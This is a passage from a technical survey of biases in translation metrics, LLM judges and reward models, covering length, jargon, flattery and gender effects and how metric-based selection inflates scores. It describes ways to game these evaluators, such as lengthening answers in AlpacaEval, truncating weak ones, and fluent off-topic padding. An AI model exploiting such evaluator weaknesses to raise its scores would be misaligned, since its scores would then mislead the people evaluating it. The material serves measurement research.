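The last column of the table matters more for rankings. The strongest retraining made COMET's weight for numbers ten times as large, but its correlation with human ratings of whole systems fell only from 0.972 to 0.963 for translation into German and from 0.998 to 0.997 for translation from German. As in the worked model, the correlation was close to 1 under very different weights on the same kind of error. The result also suggests that wrong numbers did little to separate the systems in that year's evaluation.

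All these figures are for versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021 and cover only German and English. A later version, COMET-22, was still a baseline at WMT in 2025. According to Lavie, it uses the same type of language model and was trained on the WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other dataset. Amrhein and Sennrich used ratings from the same years for retraining. The weakness could easily have survived, but only repeating the test on COMET-22 would show whether it did.

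### Length at equal quality

Length is a property of the whole text, so there is no single edit to make. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, instead compare texts of different lengths but equal quality. With $\hat\theta(x,y)$ for a QE metric's score of translation $y$ of source $x$, and $\theta$ for the true quality according to human raters, they define the bias at length $l$ as

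$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta, l) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta(x,y)] - \theta$$

The average is over all pairs of that length. If every text in a group has the same $\theta$, an unbiased metric should give the same average score at every length.

Zhang and colleagues' first experiment lengthened the source and the translation together. Professionals had translated the documents from English into ten languages, and other professionals had revised and often completely rewritten the translations. From each of 472 documents, Zhang and colleagues took the first segment, which was one or two sentences long, then the first two segments, and so on up to five. They treat the translations as free of errors, so adding segments should not change the score. All six metrics in this experiment gave the longer passages lower scores in all ten languages.

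The second experiment kept the source fixed and varied only how wordy the translation was. A language model rephrased reference translations of 200 to 500 tokens. For each source, Zhang and colleagues selected two versions that a reference-based metric scored similarly, and kept the pair only if two professional annotators independently judged the versions equal in quality. That left 1,759 pairs. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher half the time.

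The table combines the results of the two experiments. Each drop is on a scale of 0 to 100 and is shown as a range over the ten languages. The last five rows show LLM judges that mark errors in the MQM style.

| Metric | Drop from one segment to five | Prefers shorter, from English | Prefers shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
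| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

On this scale a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20. Adding four segments of correct text therefore lowers the MetricX score about as much as one or two minor errors would. That drop is large if the translations contain no errors. But MQM penalties add up over a text, so a drop of 4 to 8 points would be fair if a strict annotator could find one or two small faults in the four added segments. This is possible even in revised professional work. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to be explained this way. Their argument is more convincing for Qwen's drop of 13.5 points than for CometKiwi's drop of 1.5.

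The second experiment is safer on this point, because people compared the actual texts. The preferences it found are mostly small. With around 900 pairs in each direction, chance alone can easily shift a percentage by two or three points, so several figures in the table are indistinguishable from 50%. The clearest cases are CometKiwi's preference for shorter translations into English and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for longer ones in both directions. CometKiwi's preference also tended to grow with the difference in length. For Korean into English, it preferred the shorter version 55% of the time when the lengths differed by up to 20 tokens and 92% of the time when they differed by 20 to 40, though the second figure is based on only 25 pairs. The near-neutral results for Llama and Qwen cover only about half of the pairs, because their output was often unusable on longer texts.

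The two biases would affect different decisions. When several systems translate the same document, a penalty for long passages lowers all their scores by a similar amount and should hardly change their order. The penalty matters when someone filters training data with a fixed cut-off score, because long documents will fail more often than short ones of the same quality. A preference between shorter and longer versions of one text directly affects QE re-ranking, which chooses among such versions.

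Zhang and colleagues traced the penalty on long passages to MetricX's training data, in which few long texts have perfect human scores. The model could thus learn that length itself predicts errors. They tried three ways of reducing the length effects:

- **A reference.** Versions of MetricX that also see a reference had a smaller length penalty, but still had one.
- **A larger model.** Across three sizes of MetricX, the preference for shorter translations from English rose slightly, from 51.6% to 54.7%. This makes it unlikely that the smaller models simply lacked capacity, but Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with lengthening passages, where the penalty was larger.
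- **Training on error density.** They trained a version of MetricX to predict the error score divided by the length of the text, and multiplied its prediction by the length again afterwards. This reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments.

The density-trained model stayed within 1.5 points of the original on two standard measures of agreement with human ratings. It did slightly better than the original on single sentences and slightly worse on the longest passages, which is a little surprising because the remedy was aimed at long texts. One possible reason is that multiplying the predicted density by length magnifies small mistakes in longer texts, although a correct prediction of zero errors stays at zero.

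They also tested how length and errors interact by having Gemini 2.5 Pro insert one error into the first segment of each German or Chinese passage. After a major error, MetricX's score changed less as correct segments followed, while a minor error left the length penalty mostly unchanged. Accuracy errors moved the scores more than fluency errors did.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of texts built to expose a particular weakness in metrics. DEMETR (Karpinska et al., 2022) is an early example for translation. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the finding that omissions and repetitions can mislead neural metrics. Another example is ACES, a group of challenge sets about translation accuracy, which WMT offered as a model to entrants in 2025.

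WMT regularly includes challenge sets in its evaluation and organises the work in three rounds. "Breakers" first submit difficult examples. Metric developers, or "builders", then score them along with the ordinary test data, and the breakers analyse the results. One advantage is that the people looking for weaknesses usually didn't build the metric. WMT invited new sets again in 2026, including some for a task on recognising error-free segments.

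Gender allows an unusually clean test of metrics. English, Turkish and Finnish sentences often mention someone's occupation without indicating gender, while languages such as Spanish or Arabic require a masculine or feminine form. If the source leaves the gender open, both translations are equally correct and should get the same score, so no one needs to estimate how much an error should lower the score. For GAMBIT+, one of the 2025 challenge sets, Filandrianos and colleagues wrote two translations of each source that differ only in the gender of the occupation and the words that agree with it. The set covers 33 language pairs, with more than 8,500 sources for each.

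Lavie reports that all ten metrics in the analysis scored the two forms differently, by statistically significant amounts. With so many sentences, even a trivial difference would be significant, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. The average gap, on a normalised scale, was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for RankedCOMET, but under 4% for several others. Most metrics favoured masculine forms overall, but the preference often reversed for occupations stereotypically associated with women, such as nursing and cleaning.

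According to the WMT proceedings, UvA-MT uses a language model's uncertainty as a stand-in for translation quality. This may explain its gap. If the masculine form of an occupation is more common in the model's training text, the model will assign it a higher probability and the metric will score it higher. Perplexity would be rewarding common wording here just as it does in grammar correction. The gaps under 4% show that a metric can largely avoid the problem.

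*Watching the Watchers* (2024) finds that QE metrics score masculine forms higher and penalise gender-neutral ones, and that this bias carries over when developers use the metrics to filter data or choose outputs. The bias won't affect rankings if every system defaults to masculine forms, but a system that used neutral wording would lose points, even where that wording is the more faithful translation.

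The three other 2025 sets cover quite different ground:

- **CoDrift** contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Tan and colleagues generated them with language models and varied how long the irrelevant part was and how far it strayed from the topic. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores.
- **MSLC25** tests low-quality translations and odd cases, including empty strings, text in the wrong language and English spelling variants. Some metrics gave unexpected scores to empty strings.
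- **SSA-MTE** doesn't alter texts at all. It has about 12,800 human ratings of translations in 11 language pairs that involve African languages. Most metrics' correlations with the ratings were below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa they fell to about 0.1. MetricX-25, a supervised model with 12 billion parameters, did only about as well as chrF.

Of the four sets, CoDrift is the most worrying for anyone who optimises a translation system against a QE metric. The system could learn to raise its score by adding fluent padding, and a metric that misses the change of subject wouldn't penalise it. None of the sets specifically targets numbers, so they don't show whether current metrics still underweight them.

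### From an artificial error to a ranking

A controlled change shows how a metric reacts to an error, but not how often systems make that error. Amrhein and Sennrich acknowledge that the low weight COMET gives to numbers may do less harm when evaluating beam search outputs, which contained few wrong numbers. They add that other research from 2021 found that commercial systems still mistranslated numbers, and that such errors may be more common in unfamiliar subject areas or in languages with little training data.

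Their measurements can be used to estimate roughly how much this bias affects a ranking. Against human references, COMET deducted 0.068 for a wrong number and 0.360 for a changed noun. If human raters would penalise the two equally, COMET deducts about 0.29 too little for each wrong number. If one system makes one more such error per 100 sentences than its rival, its average score is about 0.003 too high, which can change the order only if the two systems are almost tied. With ten more errors per 100 sentences, its score is about 0.03 too high. For comparison, COMET's average scores for the two human translations of the German test set differed by 0.022 when Amrhein and Sennrich compared each translation with the 100 samples.

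An error can also become more frequent once developers optimise against the metric. A survey of beam search outputs could have led someone to dismiss a weakness in COMET that became important when a developer later used COMET as a utility metric.

Artificially constructed texts can also leave out the mistakes that matter most. MAEGE builds its texts from errors that learners made and humans corrected, so it contains no output that is perfectly grammatical but has lost the meaning of its source. Choshen and Abend think this partly explains why LT, which checks grammar and ignores meaning, was the best metric in their tests. If a system rewrites sentences freely, LT could rank a fluent output that changes the writer's meaning above a clumsy correction that preserves it.

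## Controlled changes to answers scored by LLM judges and reward models

When researchers alter a correction or a translation, they usually know in advance which way the score should move, but with open-ended answers they seldom do. A longer answer may be padded or more thorough, and a bulleted list may help one reader and annoy another. People respond to length and layout too, so researchers testing an LLM judge or a reward model need to compare changes in its scores with people's reactions to the same edits.

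### One answer in two versions

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite each answer to add the feature and change nothing else.

Comparing the original with the rewrite would not separate the effect of the feature from the effects of GPT-4o's habits as a rewriter. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o shorten the longer version, and compared the two rewrites. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. Three people also voted on each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

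On average, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so this preference isn't a bias. The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

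Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that a model disagreed with the majority of voters on 39.4% of individual pairs on average. This figure reflects both weighting bias and random disagreement, some of it from the voters. The paper's measure of agreement between voters gives a pair 1 if the vote was unanimous and two-thirds if it was two to one. Three people tossing coins would average 0.75, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie, as these voters could. The voters averaged 0.72 on length and 0.74 on flattery, so their votes on a single pair are weak evidence of which version was better. The averages are more reliable, because about 90 pairs per feature had a clear majority and a 26-point gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size.

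The rewriting is a more serious weakness because it can change more than the intended feature. In the published example for length, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress levels. The long one adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it also contains more information and more technical language. The vagueness result has a different problem, because the three voters were the researchers, who already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

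### How a mild preference could become a strong one

The reward models' training data may partly explain this. Among 2,500 of its human-labelled pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary answers. Once the rewriting separated jargon from expertise, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time, but the reward models still rewarded it. This resembles extremal Goodhart, where a relationship that fits ordinary data fails on unusual cases.

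More data of the same kind might not help. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that many different reward functions can explain the same set of preferences, however large the set. If good answers in the data tend to be long, one of these functions might reward length.

### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval shows how a judge's preference for longer answers can change a ranking. In this benchmark, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The designers did not correct for length at first because the people in their data had shown similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could raise their models' scores considerably by making answers longer.

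In response, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They used a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the model's answer:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{\sigma}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. The calculation has three steps:

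1. Estimate the difficulty of every instruction from the results of all models together.
2. For each model separately, fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to the judge's verdicts.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction, and average.

Suppose $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 0.9$, and ignore difficulty. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 55% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers that chance to 38%.

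Dubois and colleagues checked the result by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Standard | Standard, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
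| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without length control, adding one sentence to Claude 2.1's prompt put it well ahead of GPT-4 with its standard prompt, 24.4% to 15.8%. The two were level when length was controlled for.

Length control also changed the leaderboard. Before it was applied, a version of the small open model Mistral that used the best of 16 answers had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, whose answers were only a little over half as long. With length control, the Mistral version fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus rose to 40.4%. GPT-4 from June 2023 gained 20 places.

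To see whether the new order was better, Dubois and colleagues compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). Arena voters may also like long answers, so zero isn't necessarily the right weight for length. The higher correlation suggests only that zero was closer to the voters' weight than the judge's own weight was.

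Later work found several limits:

- **Prompting still works.** *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length it was told to aim for.
- **The regression needs both long and short answers.** If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data can't show how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.
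- **Length can carry information.** *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) concludes that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, and proposes comparing answers of similar length instead.

The third objection matters most because, if it is right, length control takes away some credit that a good answer deserves. However, the paper measures information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Almost any added text increases it, including text that no reader wants, so the result doesn't show that the extra information was useful.

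Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the win rate. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%.

### Newer models that penalise length

More recent reward models and judges often have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct one (about 480). A correct answer should beat a wrong one at any length, so the test needs no human votes.

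An older DeBERTa-based reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one no more often than chance when the two were similar in length, but much more often when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer higher. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. QE metrics also penalize long translations, but the cause seems to be different.

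The same models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the model favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models on pairs of answers that people had ranked. They used a language model to add a feature to the worse answer and reduce it in the better one, then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. "All tests" in the table covers up to 12 kinds of change.

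| Model | Accuracy before | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting | Flipped, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |

The reward models in the last two rows have almost the same accuracy, but one changed its correct verdicts twice as often as the other, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee correct weights here either.

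The flip rates overstate the bias of the stronger judges, though, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

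### The judges of late 2026

The most recent comparison, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), removes some of this noise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff sent each unaltered prompt twice to measure how often a judge changed its verdict on identical input. They subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that changed after an alteration, and called the result the excess. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from 2024 and five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

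Swapping the order of the two answers, once the best-known way to change a judge's verdict, has little effect on the 2026 judges. Their excess was at most 6 points, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. Padding the better answer made all five 2026 judges switch away from it too often, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Over the twelve tests, the excess averaged 8.6 to 11.3 points for the 2026 judges, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 2026 judges are no less sensitive overall than GPT-4o, although they react to different changes.

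Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalized padding looked accurate and the penalty could go unnoticed. Lukassen and colleagues show how large this effect can be by adding fake citations to answers. Their tests included typed decision models, which are mostly language models adapted to output a probability for each option instead of text. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised these models' typical accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%.

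It is unclear whether the penalty on padding is a bias. In the padding test, both answers reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity. Padding the clearer one makes it less clear, so a judge that changes its verdict may be right. The judges' instructions told them to ignore length, but not to ignore clarity. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human ratings of the altered answers could distinguish a bias from a real change in quality, and they had none. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people preferred the shorter version about two-thirds of the time, so some penalty on padding would match human preferences.

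Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length effect in 21 judges released up to April 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because better answers are often longer and even an unbiased judge could show a positive correlation. Norman and colleagues do not report the same correlation for human verdicts, which would allow a comparison. The values are also suspiciously small, since chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.02 in a sample of about 2,400 pairs.

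*BiasReducer* (2026) uses existing human votes instead of rewritten answers. It selects pairs from Chatbot Arena in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher contradicts the human votes on these pairs. But the test leaves out every pair in which people preferred the longer answer, so a reward model that gave length exactly as much weight as people do could still fail many of these pairs, while one that always scored the shorter answer higher would get a perfect score.

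### Credit for single words

Researchers have also divided a reward model's score among the words of an answer. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) estimates Shapley-style values for an answer's tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces one token at a time with a blank and records the change in reward, much as the Sub method does with edits in a correction. Both methods are meant to give more detailed feedback when training another model, but they could also reveal which words a reward model overrates.

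Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for words that reward models overrate or underrate. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores with votes from a website where users choose between people, things and ideas.

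The reward models overvalued common words, much as perplexity favours common wording in grammar correction. They also systematically undervalued references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. One model gave *blacks* a score of −9.25, close to *killers* and *massacres*, while its highest-scoring answer, *LOVE*, got 4.56. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to avoid harmful text, because words for these groups often appear in hateful sentences. Models with similar training also differed widely, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

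Reward models rarely score one-word answers, and a word that scores badly alone may not lower the score of a full sentence. Fein and colleagues studied complete answers, measuring how predictable each was to one language model compared with nine others, as a sign of that model's writing style. The correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1 on average, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some styles. A reward model could therefore favour systems that write in a familiar style. But the study didn't make controlled changes to style, and some of those styles may belong to models that write better answers.

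## Choosing translations by metric score: what human raters found

A controlled change isolates one weakness in a metric, but when a metric is used to choose among many ordinary translations, all of its weights affect the choice, and only human ratings of the chosen translations can show whether it was good. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports an unusually broad comparison of metrics used this way. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 128 sample translations of each segment, and each of many metrics was used to pick one of them, through either MBR decoding or QE re-ranking. Kovacs and colleagues then scored every set of picks with all the metrics. Human raters also marked errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

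The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable token at each step. Choosing translations by MetricX instead lowered the average MetricX score, where lower is better, from 1.58 to 0.656. MetricX predicts MQM-style error totals, so this drop corresponds to nearly one minor error per segment. The score from XCOMET-XXL, a large metric from the COMET family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the score from chrF, a character-matching formula, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

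The raters generally found that choosing translations with any single metric gave no improvement over greedy decoding, and significant losses in some language pairs. The large gain in MetricX score was therefore mostly or entirely score inflation. Only one rater scored each translation, so the ratings are noisy and a small real gain could have gone undetected, but a gain as large as MetricX predicted would have been much harder to miss.

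### Better fluency, worse accuracy

The totals don't show that fluency, which covers grammar and natural wording, often improved while accuracy often suffered. In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, "not yet" becomes "don't have it in stock yet". The longer reply sounds natural and gives a fuller answer, but it adds a claim about stock. It would mislead someone who had asked whether a parcel had arrived, and nothing in the wording would alert them to the mistake.

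Under MQM, a major error adds 5 points to the penalty and a minor error adds 1, so the total penalty can rise even when most sentences improve. Suppose that choosing by metric removes one minor fluency error from each of four sentences but introduces one major accuracy error in a fifth. The total penalty then rises from 4 to 5.

A metric whose choices follow this pattern probably gives accuracy errors too little weight relative to fluency errors. That fits Amrhein and Sennrich's finding that COMET barely penalised wrong numbers. But the ratings don't directly measure how much weight the metrics give each type of error. The choices also depend on the pool of samples, since a metric can only choose a fluent but inaccurate translation if the model produces one.

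### Earlier studies that favoured MBR decoding

Human raters had judged this approach much more favourably a few years earlier. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, drew 1,024 from a model with 581 million. Both studies used BLEURT as the utility metric and had professional translators rate the results under MQM. The table shows average penalties per segment, so lower is better. The 2021 rows are for the newer of that study's two BLEURT versions, and the 2023 rows are for the best sampling method.

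| Study | Language pair | Beam search | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | English–German | 2.03 | 1.66 |
| 2021 | German–English | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | English–German | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| 2023 | German–English | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| 2023 | English–Chinese | 4.77 | 3.61 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 3.61 | 3.02 |

MBR decoding did better in every row, and every difference was statistically significant except the one for German–English in 2021. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (Tomani, Vilar and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement for English–German, from 1.81 to 1.41, with only 50 candidates per sentence. In *RMBR* (2022), three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 German sentences, and MBR decoding with COMET came first.

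These gains were real, but the metric scores exaggerated them. In the 2021 study, BLEURT ranked the English–German MBR translations above a professional human translation, with scores of 79.0 and 75.6. But the raters penalized the MBR translations much more heavily, giving them a penalty of 1.66 compared with 0.39 for the human translation.

The 2023 study also shows that raising the BLEURT score further could make translations worse. Freitag and colleagues compared sampling temperatures of 1 and 2, where the higher temperature produces more diverse samples. For English–German, the higher temperature raised BLEURT from 78.6 to 79.6 but also raised the human penalty from 1.04 to 1.26. Raters preferred the lower temperature in all four language pairs. More diverse samples may contain better translations, but they also give the metric more chances to pick one that it overrates.

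QE re-ranking has had more mixed results. In the 2021 study, professionals scored translations from 0 to 6. Beam search scored 4.47 and MBR decoding 4.67, but translations chosen by two QE versions of COMET scored only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of these contained serious errors or had nothing to do with the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the pool of samples was part of the cause, because QE re-ranking, unlike MBR decoding, doesn't use the other samples to rule out one that is unrelated to the source.

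*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports two human evaluations. In both, translations chosen by re-ranking with a quality estimation version of COMET scored lower than those chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET, with 93.5 against 94.4 in one and 76.3 against 83.7 in the other.

Tomani and colleagues had more success with QE re-ranking, which lowered the penalty from 1.81 to 1.50. They used a newer QE metric based on MetricX and excluded very improbable tokens when sampling, which should have removed many of the worst candidates. The 2021 failure therefore reflects the samples and the QE models of the time as much as the method.

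### Whether better baselines explain the difference

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because baseline translations have become more fluent. If an older model's usual output was often awkward, choosing a more fluent sample could be worth an occasional loss of accuracy. Gemini's greedy output is already fluent, so choosing another sample improves fluency less, and the improvement no longer outweighs the losses in accuracy.

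Tomani and colleagues also trained a stronger baseline on only the better half of their data, and the automatic scores offer some indirect support. QE re-ranking raised the original baseline's COMET score from 85.8 to 86.9 but left the stronger baseline's score almost unchanged, moving it from 87.0 to 86.9. The gain from MBR decoding shrank from 1.0 with the original baseline to 0.4 with the stronger one. However, nobody rated the stronger baseline's translations, and the quality of the training data affects accuracy as well as fluency.

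The error counts from 2021 fit the explanation less well. For English–German, they compare how many major errors of each type the raters found:

| Type of major error | Beam search | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 |
| Mistranslation | 70 | 58 |
| Awkward style | 66 | 46 |
| Omission | 18 | 7 |

Mistranslations and omissions are both accuracy errors, and both became less common with MBR decoding, so in 2021 the method was not just trading accuracy for fluency. The published counts leave out error types that were about equally common under both methods. The counts don't include additions, the kind of error in the stock example, so MBR decoding probably didn't reduce those much.

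A weaker baseline doesn't guarantee a larger gain either. Freitag and colleagues repeated their test with a smaller, 93-million-parameter model. MBR decoding raised its BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but lowered its human score from 4.31 to 3.55 on the six-point scale. If most of the samples are poor, the one that most resembles the others may be poor too. Selection seems to help only when a model produces good translations but doesn't reliably rank them first. If so, older large models had much to gain, very weak ones had too few good samples, and Gemini's greedy output was already about as good as anything a single metric could select from the pool.

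Better baselines plausibly explain part of the difference in results, but the studies also differ in their languages, sample sizes and raters. A cleaner test would apply the same metrics to samples from an old and a new model and have the same people rate translations from both.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) report a more recent human evaluation in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They translated English into Japanese with five sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5 and used a 2022 version of CometKiwi to choose the best of 1,024 samples. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model using ESA.

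| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

QE re-ranking improved all five models, but the largest ones gained much less, which is consistent with better baselines leaving less room for improvement. With only 50 segments, the gains for the two largest models could partly be chance. Single samples from the 7-billion-parameter model even scored slightly below those from the 3-billion-parameter model.

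Tan and colleagues compared the chosen translation with one random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy output, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Random sampling sometimes picks an improbable word and spoils the sentence, so much of the gain Tan and colleagues found may come from avoiding bad samples. Greedy decoding could avoid many of the same errors with almost no extra computation. Their study shows that CometKiwi's scores can separate good samples from bad ones in Japanese, but not that choosing among 1,024 samples beats ordinary decoding.

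The annotators gave the human reference translations 73.5, slightly less than they gave the largest model's selected output. *REBEAL* (2026) argues more generally that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics fail to reflect this. If so, similarity to a reference is becoming a less useful way to tell which of two good candidates is better.

### Why a different neural metric is also misled

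Researchers know not to evaluate translations with the same metric used to choose them. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the resulting distortion metric interference and proposes a way to reduce it. The usual precaution is to evaluate with another metric. But in the Gemini experiment, XCOMET-XXL scores also rose when translations were chosen with MetricX. Kovacs and colleagues found more generally that neural metrics overestimated translations chosen with other neural metrics, as well as those chosen with the same metric.

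The likely reason is that the metrics share biases. Many learn from the same WMT ratings and build on similar language models. Tomani and colleagues acknowledge this about the two metrics they used, MetricX to choose translations and COMET to evaluate them. If both metrics overrate fluent additions, a translation chosen with one will also score too high on the other.

We can illustrate the size of the effect with the earlier model of selection, in which the best of 100 samples gained about 1.8 in quality and another 1.8 in bias. If an evaluation metric's bias has a correlation of 0.5 with the utility metric's bias, the chosen translation's expected bias under the evaluation metric is half as large, about 0.9. We also assume that greedy output is 1.8 better than an average sample and that neither metric is biased towards it.

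| Measured by | Greedy output | Best of 100 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility metric | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Evaluation metric | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Human raters | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

The gains are calculated before rounding. These hypothetical numbers reproduce the pattern in the Gemini experiment, with a large gain on the utility metric, a smaller one on a related metric, and none in human ratings. The evaluation metric would measure the gain correctly only if its bias were uncorrelated with the utility metric's.

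Tomani and colleagues trained a translation model to add a quality label to each of its translations, using labels based on the QE version of MetricX, and then kept the translation with the best label out of 1,024. The MetricX score rose from 80.2 to 82.0 (higher is better), and COMET rose from 85.8 to 86.5, a statistically significant increase. But human raters judged the quality to be worse, with their penalty rising from 1.81 to 2.07.

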